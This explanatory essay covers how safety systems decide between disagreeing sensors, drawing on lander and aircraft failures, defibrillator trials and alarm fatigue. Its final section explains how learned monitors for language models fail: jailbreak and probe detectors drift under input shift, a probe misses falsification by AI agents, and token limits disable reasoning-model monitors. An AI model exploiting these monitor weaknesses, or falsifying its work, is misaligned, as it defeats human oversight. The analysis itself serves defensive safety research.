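The lander's radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance to altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine is 1 when the beam points straight down but about −0.97 at 165 degrees, so a correct distance of 4 km would become an altitude of −3.9 km.

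| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Software orders the parachute to open |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on and begins to measure distance correctly |
| 14:46:46 | Software starts using the radar despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute and rear cover |
| 14:46:51 | Braking thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
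| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The consistency check did detect the problem, because changes in altitude and speed from the radar disagreed with those from the motion sensors for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault. They also knew that the craft could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the software to use it anyway after a time limit. The software then combined a correct distance with a false orientation.

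The negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute. It also stopped the thrusters, which were supposed to switch off when the lander's combined energy from height and speed was low enough. The altitude was so negative that the energy from height outweighed the energy from speed, so the lander met this condition immediately. The thrusters ran for three seconds, the shortest time the control logic allowed.

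The inquiry recommended several simple checks that could have caught the error. Altitude cannot be negative, for instance, and it cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. Software can also compare the altitude and acceleration with the planned descent, and check that the lander is not accelerating downwards faster than gravity allows. The radar's echoes were also evidence against the false orientation, since a nearly upside-down lander would not have received them from the ground.

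After rejecting the altitude, the lander would still have needed a way to land, so the inquiry recommended backup modes and suggested using the radar to work out which way was down. It believed that the equipment on board might have achieved a landing even after the orientation error. A second rotation sensor with the same range would probably not have helped, because it would have reached its limit at the same time.

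The inquiry also found weaknesses in the preparations. The project's simulations left out the repeated changes in a supersonic parachute's area, which were enough on their own to explain the violent swinging. NASA's more detailed model produced many cases in which the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit. Nobody had tested the sensor at its limit after delivery or recorded how long the flag lasted. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, in which case the other weaknesses would probably have remained hidden.

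### The Hakuto-R lunar lander

Schiaparelli's software combined a correct radar reading with a false orientation. The software on the Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, rejected correct altitude readings.

The lander began its descent to the Moon from about 100 km on 26 April 2023. Near its landing site it passed over a crater rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude correctly showed a sharp rise. ispace (2023) explained that this measurement differed from the lander's own estimate by more than expected, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on.

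ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed. Over flat ground, the altitude of a smoothly descending lander should never jump upwards. But the lander was measuring its distance from the ground, which can change abruptly even when the spacecraft's own motion does not.

Without the sensor, the lander relied on its false estimate. It slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and calculated that its altitude was zero when it was about 5 km up. At that speed, it would have taken almost an hour and a half to reach the surface, but it ran out of fuel first and probably fell the rest of the way. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the 5 km error. ispace did not explain the rest in its announcement, but an estimate can become less accurate over time without altitude measurements to correct it.

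The company had changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021. It had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The filter's limit was therefore based on an outdated assumption about the ground.

Waiting to see whether the jump in altitude lasted might have helped, because altitude stays high after the lander passes a cliff and then falls smoothly during the descent. A terrain map could also have shown that the lander had just crossed a crater rim.

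ispace said it would improve its software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions. Its second lander probably crashed on 5 June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reported problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor, which is not evidence that the same filter failed again.

### False actions and missing protection

Each check depended on an assumption about what a fault would look like:

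| Case | Assumption | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | One unit's false angles would be isolated or would last over a second | Short spikes came 1.2 seconds apart | False action |
| XL Airways 888T | Two sensors would not fail in the same way | Two froze at similar angles | Missing protection |
| A321 near Pamplona | Two sensors would not fail in the same way | Two froze at similar angles | False action |
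| Schiaparelli | A disagreement would come from the radar | The orientation estimate was wrong | False action |
| Hakuto-R | A large, sudden disagreement would come from a faulty altitude sensor | The ground dropped by 3 km | Missing altitude data |

A false action is usually obvious at once, and the Qantas pilots knew immediately that something was wrong. But the XL Airways sensors had been frozen for about 40 minutes when the crew tried to use the protection, and on an ordinary flight the protection might have been missing until landing without anyone noticing.

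If any single sensor could trigger the protection, the third sensor could have done so on the XL Airways flight. But on Qantas 72, unit 1 could then have pushed the nose down without its data being checked against the other two units.

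## What should a system do when it cannot tell which sensor is right?

When two sensors disagree and nothing else shows which is wrong, a system has four options. It can trip, as the US EPR reactor does when too few valid channels remain. It can keep running, as the Space Shuttle's main engines did after the computer had disqualified both temperature sensors. It can switch off the function that needs the sensors and warn the operator. Or it can leave the decision to a person, which helps only if that person has enough time and information to make a better decision than the system would.

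### The cost rule

The choice depends on how likely the danger is and how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the readings. If the system does nothing, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed danger. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless action. Acting is therefore right when

p × (cost of a missed danger) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless action).

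The system should act when p, the probability that the danger is real, exceeds the harm from a needless action divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a needless action, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose a chemical plant has two pressure switches and only one signals a trip. An explosion would cost $100 million and a needless shutdown $200,000, so the plant should trip if the probability of danger, p, exceeds about 0.2%. Suppose also that each switch, like the channels in the earlier voting example, trips falsely 4.5 times per million hours and has a 3.3% chance of being dead. Together, the two switches produce 9 false disagreements per million hours. If the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years, that is 11.4 times per million hours. Exactly one switch will be dead on about 6.4% of those occasions, which adds 0.73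 genuine disagreements per million hours. So p is 0.73 ÷ 9.73, or 7.5%, and the plant should trip, even though about 12 out of 13 such trips will be needless.

Now suppose the switches measure oil pressure on a ship in a narrow channel, and the probability of danger is again 7.5%. Stopping the engine there carries a 5% chance of a grounding that would cost $400 million, an expected cost of $20 million. Running without oil would wreck the $10 million engine and leave the ship adrift with the same risk of grounding, for a total expected cost of $30 million. The engine should therefore be stopped only if the probability of danger exceeds 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, so in this case it should keep running.

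In open water, where a needless stop might cost $20,000, the threshold for the same ship falls to 0.2% and the engine should stop. A shutdown system that doesn't account for the ship's position, like the FMG Nicola's, can't make that distinction.

These costs are invented, but p is usually harder to estimate than the costs. If dangerous pressure occurred at the plant once in 1,000 years instead of once in ten, p would be about 0.08%, and the rule would favour carrying on with the same readings. Few plants have records long enough to tell those two rates apart.

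### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Uncertainty about p is a good argument for tripping on any doubt. A designer who cannot estimate p to within a factor of 100 may still be confident that losing a day's production is much less serious than an explosion. A trip also forces someone to find the fault, whereas a plant that doesn't trip may run for months with a doubtful sensor. But the argument holds only if the plant is really safe after a trip.

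A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault because stopping is itself dangerous. When its sensors disagree, it must therefore identify the faulty channel and have enough good ones left to continue. Three sensors usually allow this, but on XL Airways flight 888T two sensors froze and agreed with each other. The extra logic can also cause a false action, as the A330's filter did on Qantas flight 72.

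Designers can use both approaches in one aircraft. In its review after the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) approved new autopilot software for the aircraft. In several modes, the autopilot now disconnects one second after the stall warning starts, and the pilots take over. The change does not apply to landings that use both autopilot channels, partly because the autopilot has to remain available in poor visibility. Handing over control close to the ground in fog could be worse than letting the autopilot continue.

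The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing's original hazard assessment had assumed that the crew would respond promptly.

### The redesign of MCAS

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to return to service in November 2020. In the original design, MCAS could lower the nose repeatedly based on readings from a single angle-of-attack vane. Each flight control computer now receives both vanes' readings and compares them once the flaps are up.

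| Readings received | Response |
|---|---|
| Two valid angles no more than 5.5° apart | MCAS works normally |
| Two valid angles more than 5.5° apart for a set time | MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| One valid angle, because the electronics detected a fault in the other vane's circuit | MCAS continues with the remaining vane |

Boeing chose a threshold of 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The faults in both crashes were far larger, at 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines one.

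When the vanes disagree, the computers switch off both MCAS and Speed Trim, a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as the speed changes. A light shows the pilots that both have stopped, but they don't have to do anything. This is a sensible use of the cost rule. Without MCAS, the control column feels lighter than the regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, but tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed the aircraft's basic stall behaviour is acceptable. By contrast, false activations of MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

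The third row of the table is more surprising, because MCAS can again run on a single vane. The difference is that the system has identified which vane failed. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and other changes limit what MCAS could do if one occurred.

When the vanes are within 5.5 degrees of each other, MCAS uses the middle value of the two current angles and its own previous result. Suppose that MCAS activates above 12 degrees and the previous result was 5. If the vanes read 9 and 13, the middle value is 9 and MCAS does not activate. If they read 13 and 14, the middle value is 13 and it does. Both vanes must therefore be above the threshold, as in 2oo2 voting. The FAA said the method was meant to reduce the effect of a vane whose reading oscillates slightly.

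Boeing also limited the harm from any false activation that gets past these checks:

- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it resets only after the angle has fallen well below it. The pilots' trim switches pause MCAS but no longer reset it.
- The angle must rise from low to high after the flaps are up. A vane that is already stuck high at that point, as the Ethiopian one was, cannot start MCAS.
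- One activation can move the stabiliser by no more than 2.5 degrees in total.
- If the stabiliser moves too far from its position at the first activation, MCAS switches off while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

The last limit should never be needed if the others work. It protects against faults the designers have not foreseen, because it depends on the stabiliser's position and not on whether either vane is right.

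The review also uncovered a rare computer fault that could drive the stabiliser the wrong way. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and blocks them if they differ for a total of one second. Both computers use the same sensor data for this check, so it can detect a faulty computer but not a faulty vane. Differences between the computers' inputs had triggered a warning light during test flights of the new software, and Boeing had to revise the design.

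### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

Switching off MCAS does not correct the false angle-of-attack reading, which can still corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stall warning. The 2020 changes made it standard for the plane to alert the pilots when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but the pilots still had to work through a checklist to find out which instruments to trust.

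Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a system that tries to identify the faulty vane. Five software monitors check whether each vane behaves as it should at that point in the flight. For example, a vane should briefly turn to a high angle as the nose rises at take-off, then read close to zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. After a bird strike, a vane may swing to a very high angle and stop drawing current for its anti-ice heater, which together point to damage.

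When a vane fails one of these checks, the software either blocks its data or replaces the angle with a default value, so that the bad reading does not distort other calculations. The pilots see the message "AOA FAIL" and which side the faulty vane is on. They also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, the vibrating stall warning. Canada's regulator insisted on the switch because constant shaking and noise make it harder to fly the aircraft safely. Because a pilot might silence a genuine warning, the switch is a backup for faults that the monitors miss.

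Boeing's account of the system mentions only monitors that judge the two existing vanes. The monitors may settle a disagreement as a third sensor would, but on that description they do not supply a third angle. Press reports often present the system as a third sensor. *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) calls it a "third source" of angle-of-attack data, which European regulators had required, but also reports that the software runs on existing hardware. US law calls the system "synthetic", a term that normally means the angle is estimated from other instruments. For example, in still air with the wings level, an aircraft whose nose points 5 degrees above the horizon while it climbs at 3 degrees has an angle of attack of about 2 degrees. *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) describes such estimates as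 a separate technique that NASA has studied.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous 737 generation for every failure of an angle-of-attack sensor, and concluded that the monitors would have caught them all. That is encouraging, and the published checks fit the faults in both crashes. The Lion Air vane would have read far too high when it should have been near zero, and the Ethiopian vane swung suddenly to a very high angle. But past failures can't show how the monitors would handle new kinds of fault. None of the three published checks would obviously catch a vane that freezes at a normal cruising angle, as the A320's did, although the two unpublished checks might. Boeing also did not say how often the monitors would reject a good vane.

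The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the new system, on 20 October 2026, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026). The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains the two legal deadlines that this approval started for every 737 MAX model. From October 2027, one year after certification, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for a 737 MAX whose design lacks the enhanced system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. Airlines can keep flying older aircraft without these features until October 2029, after which nobody may operate a 737 MAX that lacks them. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. The company began installing the necessary wiring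 in new aircraft in 2022.

### Implanted defibrillators

Engineers can rarely compare needless actions and missed dangers in a controlled experiment, but doctors have done so with implantable cardioverter-defibrillators. These devices monitor the heart and treat dangerously fast rhythms in the ventricles, its lower chambers. They first try a short, painless burst of rapid pacing and give an electric shock if that fails. Like a trip system, a defibrillator has a setpoint, in beats per minute, and a persistence time.

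The MADIT-RIT trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device. All were at high risk, but none had yet had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The table gives the delay before treatment at each heart rate.

| Programme | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
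| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) reports the results. "Inappropriate" treatment means treatment for a rhythm that did not start in the ventricles.

| Patients with at least one | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
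| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Appropriate shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Patients who died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new programmes cut inappropriate treatment by at least three-quarters. Deaths fell by about half with the high-rate programme. They fell less with the delayed programme, and that fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Only about 34 patients died with the old programme, 16 with the high-rate programme and 21 with the delayed one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

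Most of the inappropriate treatment occurred when the device had correctly measured a fast heartbeat, but the rhythm was not the one it was meant to treat. The most common cause was a fast but regular rhythm that started above the ventricles. Atrial fibrillation and flutter, which are disorders of the upper chambers, came next. A second sensor would have given the same reading, as with the fire detector and the welder's torch.

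Other defibrillators do have a sensing problem. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, a study of a newer type with its lead outside the heart and blood vessels, recorded 74 episodes of inappropriate shocks. It attributed 41% of them to signals from outside the heart and 31% to the electrical signal of the upper chambers, which the device had counted as extra beats. Better filtering of the signal is a more direct remedy for this than a higher rate threshold.

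Appropriate treatment also became less frequent in MADIT-RIT, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular rhythms would have stopped on their own, so even a correct detection may not justify immediate action. Waiting did not clearly cause more fainting, the most obvious sign of a missed danger, but the evidence for this is weaker. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) gives a confidence interval for the high-rate programme from a 29% lower risk of fainting to almost two and a half times the risk.

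Why fewer patients died is still unclear. Most of the treatment that the new programmes avoided was pacing, so the review suggested that needless pacing might be more harmful than doctors had thought. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a later review, cites contrary evidence from a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients, in which rhythms treated with shocks were associated with 20% higher mortality, while those treated with pacing had no similar association. It also reports that longer detection times reduced unnecessary treatment in three randomised trials, and that combined analyses showed fewer deaths without more fainting. But it mentions individual patients who developed heart failure or liver failure from slow ventricular rhythms that their devices had not detected.

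In *AHA*, a news report on the trial, Stuart quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms but expected more patients to survive overall. Stuart also notes that Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

Another proposal is to ask the patient. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests confirmation through a mobile app, since some patients are fully conscious and have few symptoms when the device is about to treat them. A patient who faints cannot answer, so the device would still need a rule for acting without a reply.

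### What repeated false alarms do to people

The cost rule can justify a system whose trips are nearly always false. At the plant's threshold of 0.2%, only one trip in 500 would respond to real danger. People who work with such a system may stop taking it seriously. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf" phenomenon and links it to setting alarm thresholds very low to miss as few emergencies as possible.

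Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who respond slowly, silence the alarms or disable them. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure is self-reported and does not measure how often patients were harmed as a result.

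Experiments with drivers are less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored sound warnings about road hazards whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, while others found little difference. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

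An automatic trip needs no human response, so this evidence applies to trips only indirectly, through operators who bypass the system. If they bypassed the 2oo3 system in the earlier example 5% of the time, it would miss about 5.4% of demands instead of 0.43%. That is more than a single sensor would miss if nobody bypassed it.

The cost of a needless action should therefore include its effect on later emergencies. Suppose each false trip at the chemical plant made it one percentage point more likely that the protection would be off during the next dangerous rise in pressure. If an explosion costs $100 million, that adds an expected $1 million to the $200,000 of lost production and raises the threshold for tripping from 0.2% to about 1.2%. The plant should still trip at 7.5%, but the margin above the threshold is much smaller.

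## What happens when a learned monitor leaves its calibrated regime?

The cost rule depends on p, the probability that the danger is real. Many classifiers use a formula fitted to past examples to produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like this probability. When a learned monitor receives inputs unlike those examples, both its score and its error rates can be badly wrong.

### Setting the threshold

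Developers usually set a monitor's threshold using harmless inputs kept out of training. They run the monitor on these inputs and pick a threshold that only a small fraction of the scores exceed. With 200 inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind for Google's language model. Each is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to score prompts for signs of a cyberattack. If the score is above the threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting Gemini answer as usual. The developers chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks, with the most weight on false alarms in unrelated traffic. Like the cost rule, this balances the two kinds of error.

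A threshold set on a small sample can cause more false alarms than intended, even if the inputs never change. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 samples and set a threshold on each that gave 5% false alarms in that sample. About half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate above 5%. A safer threshold is the highest score among n harmless inputs. The probability that the true rate exceeds a target a is then at most (1 − a)ⁿ. Keeping this probability below 5% takes 59 inputs for a 5% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target.

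This guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the sample. A larger sample from the old source does not protect against a change in source.

### When the inputs change

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then gives 0.1% false alarms. If some unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as prompts in a language that was rare in the calibration sample, score 1.5 higher on average with the same spread, the threshold is only 1.59 standard deviations above their mean. About 5.6% of them then cause false alarms, 56 times the calibrated rate. If they make up a tenth of all harmless inputs, the overall rate rises to about 0.65%. Similarly, a pressure switch is more likely to trip falsely when an error moves its readings closer to the setpoint.

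The false-alarm rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) applies this limit to conformal prediction, a family of methods that also take thresholds from ranked calibration scores. For the two bell curves, the distance is 55 percentage points, ten times the actual rise. Developers can rarely use the limit because estimating the distance directly from real data is impractical. Slow change is easier to handle. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives methods whose error stays small if the inputs drift slowly enough, or if plenty of data have accumulated since a sudden change.

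Experiments show similar increases. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. They set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it monitored. The small calibration sample could explain a rate of only up to about 9%. On a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

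Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the first detector's false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detector then missed more attacks. With the language model Llama-2, its average detection rate across 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. The bell curves show how this can happen. If dangerous inputs score 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3.09 catches 82% of them. To restore a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the unfamiliar inputs, the threshold must rise to 4.59, which catches only 28%. Even when the inputs don't change, a slightly stricter false-alarm target can greatly reduce detection. In *AgentDecept* (2026), tightening the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% reduced a probe's detection of falsification by AI agents from 56.8% to 18.9%.

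The size of the shift in false-alarm rate is hard to predict. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity monitor for AI agents whose threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. That result puts the true rate for each model below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. On new types of request and source format, the monitor flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that thresholds with a target false-alarm rate of 5% gave rates of up to 79% on another dataset, although some still met the target.

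A shift can also make a monitor trip less often. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of scores exceeded a probe's threshold on the calibration text, compared with 12.7% on a set of chat instructions and 3.8% on answers containing many numbers.

### Confidence without data

The bell-curve example shifts the scores without explaining why unfamiliar inputs should score higher. One reason is that a classifier's formula continues beyond its data. Take a monitor that reads a single number, x, and whose training examples ran from 0 to 10. Most of the dangerous examples were above 8, and training produced this probability of danger:

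p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 8)))

This is the logistic function of 2(x − 8).

| Reading | Probability of danger | Within the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12% | Yes |
| 8 | 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 98% | Yes |
| 40 | Practically 100% | No |

At 40, the formula gives a chance of less than one in a billion billion billion that there is no danger. No data support that figure. A curve that matched this one from 0 to 10 and then fell back to zero at 20 would fit the training examples equally well.

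The probability depends on how far the reading is from 8, where the two outcomes are equally likely, and not on how far it is from the nearest training example. The monitor can therefore be most confident where there is the least training data, and raising the threshold from 50% to 99.9% would not stop it from tripping at 40.

A range check would catch a reading of 40. But a classifier receives an image or a prompt as thousands of numbers, and each can be within its usual range even when the combination is unlike anything in the training data.

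### ReLU networks far from their training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network behaves like the logistic monitor. In a ReLU network, each internal unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network as a whole therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the score for class k is a linear function of the input x:

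f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it away from zero in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region, the gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2 is

α(v₁ − v₂) · x + (a₁ − a₂)

and it grows without limit as α increases. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(f_k) by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Only the gaps between scores affect the result, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. The logistic monitor is the simplest case, with one region and a gap of 2x − 16.

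The proof has several conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, which includes most standard image classifiers built from ReLU units.
- No two classes may have the same v in a region. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.
- The result holds for almost every direction away from zero, but there can be exceptions.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, although networks can still give high confidence to images of noise.

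The theorem also does not cover language models, because their transformer networks are not piecewise linear. A simple probe that reads their internal activity may be piecewise linear, but that activity is usually bounded.

The theorem does not determine which class receives the high confidence, so a monitor can report a danger that doesn't exist or classify a dangerous input as harmless, with near certainty in either case. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because inputs far outside the calibrated regime receive high confidence.

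Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. In these networks, each training example's influence fades with distance, so every class becomes about equally likely far from the data. For ordinary networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers to them. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

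Later researchers attacked the problem through uncertainty about the network itself. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights in a network's last layer with a bell curve of plausible values. For two classes, they proved that confidence far from the data then levels off below 100%. Suppose that the logistic monitor's slope of 2 has a standard deviation of 1. Their approximation replaces 2(x − 8) with

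2(x − 8) / √(1 + π(x − 8)²/8)

The numerator and denominator both grow with x, so the ratio never exceeds about 3.2. The probability rises from 12% to 16% at 7 and falls to 96% at 40. That is more reasonable than certainty, but a monitor with a 90% threshold would still trip.

In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi and colleagues made the network's uncertainty grow faster with distance from its data, so that it reaches its maximum far away. But even a probability of 50% would set off a monitor with a threshold of 10%, so maximal uncertainty does not by itself prevent a spurious trip. Using several ReLU networks together may not help either. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) showed that several common measures of their uncertainty also settle at fixed values as inputs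 become extreme.

Another remedy is layer normalisation, which many networks already use. It rescales the numbers passing through a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps a network's expected output within a limit, however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks, but experiments with ordinary ones gave similar results. An output within the limit can still be wrong, and the limit may be well above a monitor's threshold.

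### Unfamiliar inputs that lower the score

A monitor can also miss a real danger when its inputs are unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that outputs often moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best answer a network could give if it ignored the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. If 1% of a monitor's training examples were dangerous, its score for a very unfamiliar input would tend towards 1%, and it would probably miss a new kind of danger.

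Kang and colleagues traced this to weaker internal signals. Unfamiliar inputs matched fewer of the patterns that the networks had learned, so the signals shrank from layer to layer until the networks' built-in constants dominated the output. The tendency has exceptions, including inputs an attacker has designed to fool the network. It is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without limit, while these experiments used changes such as noise, rotation and a different artistic style. A developer cannot use either result to predict whether the score for a particular unfamiliar input will rise or fall.

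To build in a cautious default, developers can use this tendency in a way that resembles fail-safe design. In one experiment, a network estimated the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the network declined to answer more often as the images became noisier.

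Classifiers can also miss a danger because they have no way to represent it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) found that anomaly detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new ones. Long inputs can also dilute a probe's score. Suppose a probe averages its scores over a prompt, and ten harmful words score 5 each while the rest score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 words but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt more chances to contain one high-scoring word. Kramár and colleagues found that a design using weighted averages caused too many false alarms on long prompts, and that designs using maximum scores worked better.

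Missed dangers are harder to notice than false alarms. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone checks its decisions against correct labels, which may take days or weeks. Similarly, no one noticed the frozen sensors on XL Airways flight 888T until the crew needed the stall protection.

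### Four tests for the same pattern

A monitor's false alarm follows the same pattern as a faulty-sensor trip if it passes four tests. The table applies these tests to Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and to the logistic monitor, assuming that the monitor can stop a plant by itself and that a second gauge reads 5.

| Test | Flight 1951 | Logistic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The input lies outside the validated range | A height of −8 feet is impossible in flight | The reading is 40, but the training data stopped at 10 |
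| Nothing marks it as invalid | The altimeter's computer labelled the height "normal" | The formula accepts any number |
| Other available evidence disagrees | The other altimeter showed almost 2,000 feet | The second gauge reads 5 |
| The action follows from the one score or reading | The autothrottle used only the left altimeter | The monitor stops the plant |

The first test separates these misfires from ordinary errors. A monitor with a calibrated false-alarm rate of 0.1% will stop one in 1,000 familiar harmless inputs, an error rate its developers have accepted. In the bell-curve example, about one in 56 false alarms on unfamiliar inputs would have happened at the calibrated rate anyway, and nobody could tell which ones. An investigator also needs to know what was in the calibration data. With sensors, the test sometimes applies to the instrument's error instead of its reading, as with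 the 25 kPa error in the FMG Nicola's switch.

The second test fails if the system ignores a sign that the input or score is invalid. Leong gives an example involving reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three such models used as monitors produced no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Their replies were empty, and the software recorded a default score instead. It could have recognised an empty reply as a fault, like zero current from a broken wire. One model, o3, gave valid scores for half of the simple harmless prompts at 46 tokens but needed 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with an attack string attached. A limit that works in a test on harmless prompts could therefore disable the monitor on harmful ones, although the experiment didn't separate the effect of harmful content from that of length.

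With language models, there is often little evidence to check a monitor's output against. A car's radar may show an empty road while its camera classifier reports a pedestrian, but there may be no second instrument to check the intentions of someone who asks about computer security. If a human reviewer later judges the request harmless, that shows the monitor was wrong, but not that the system had contrary evidence when it acted.

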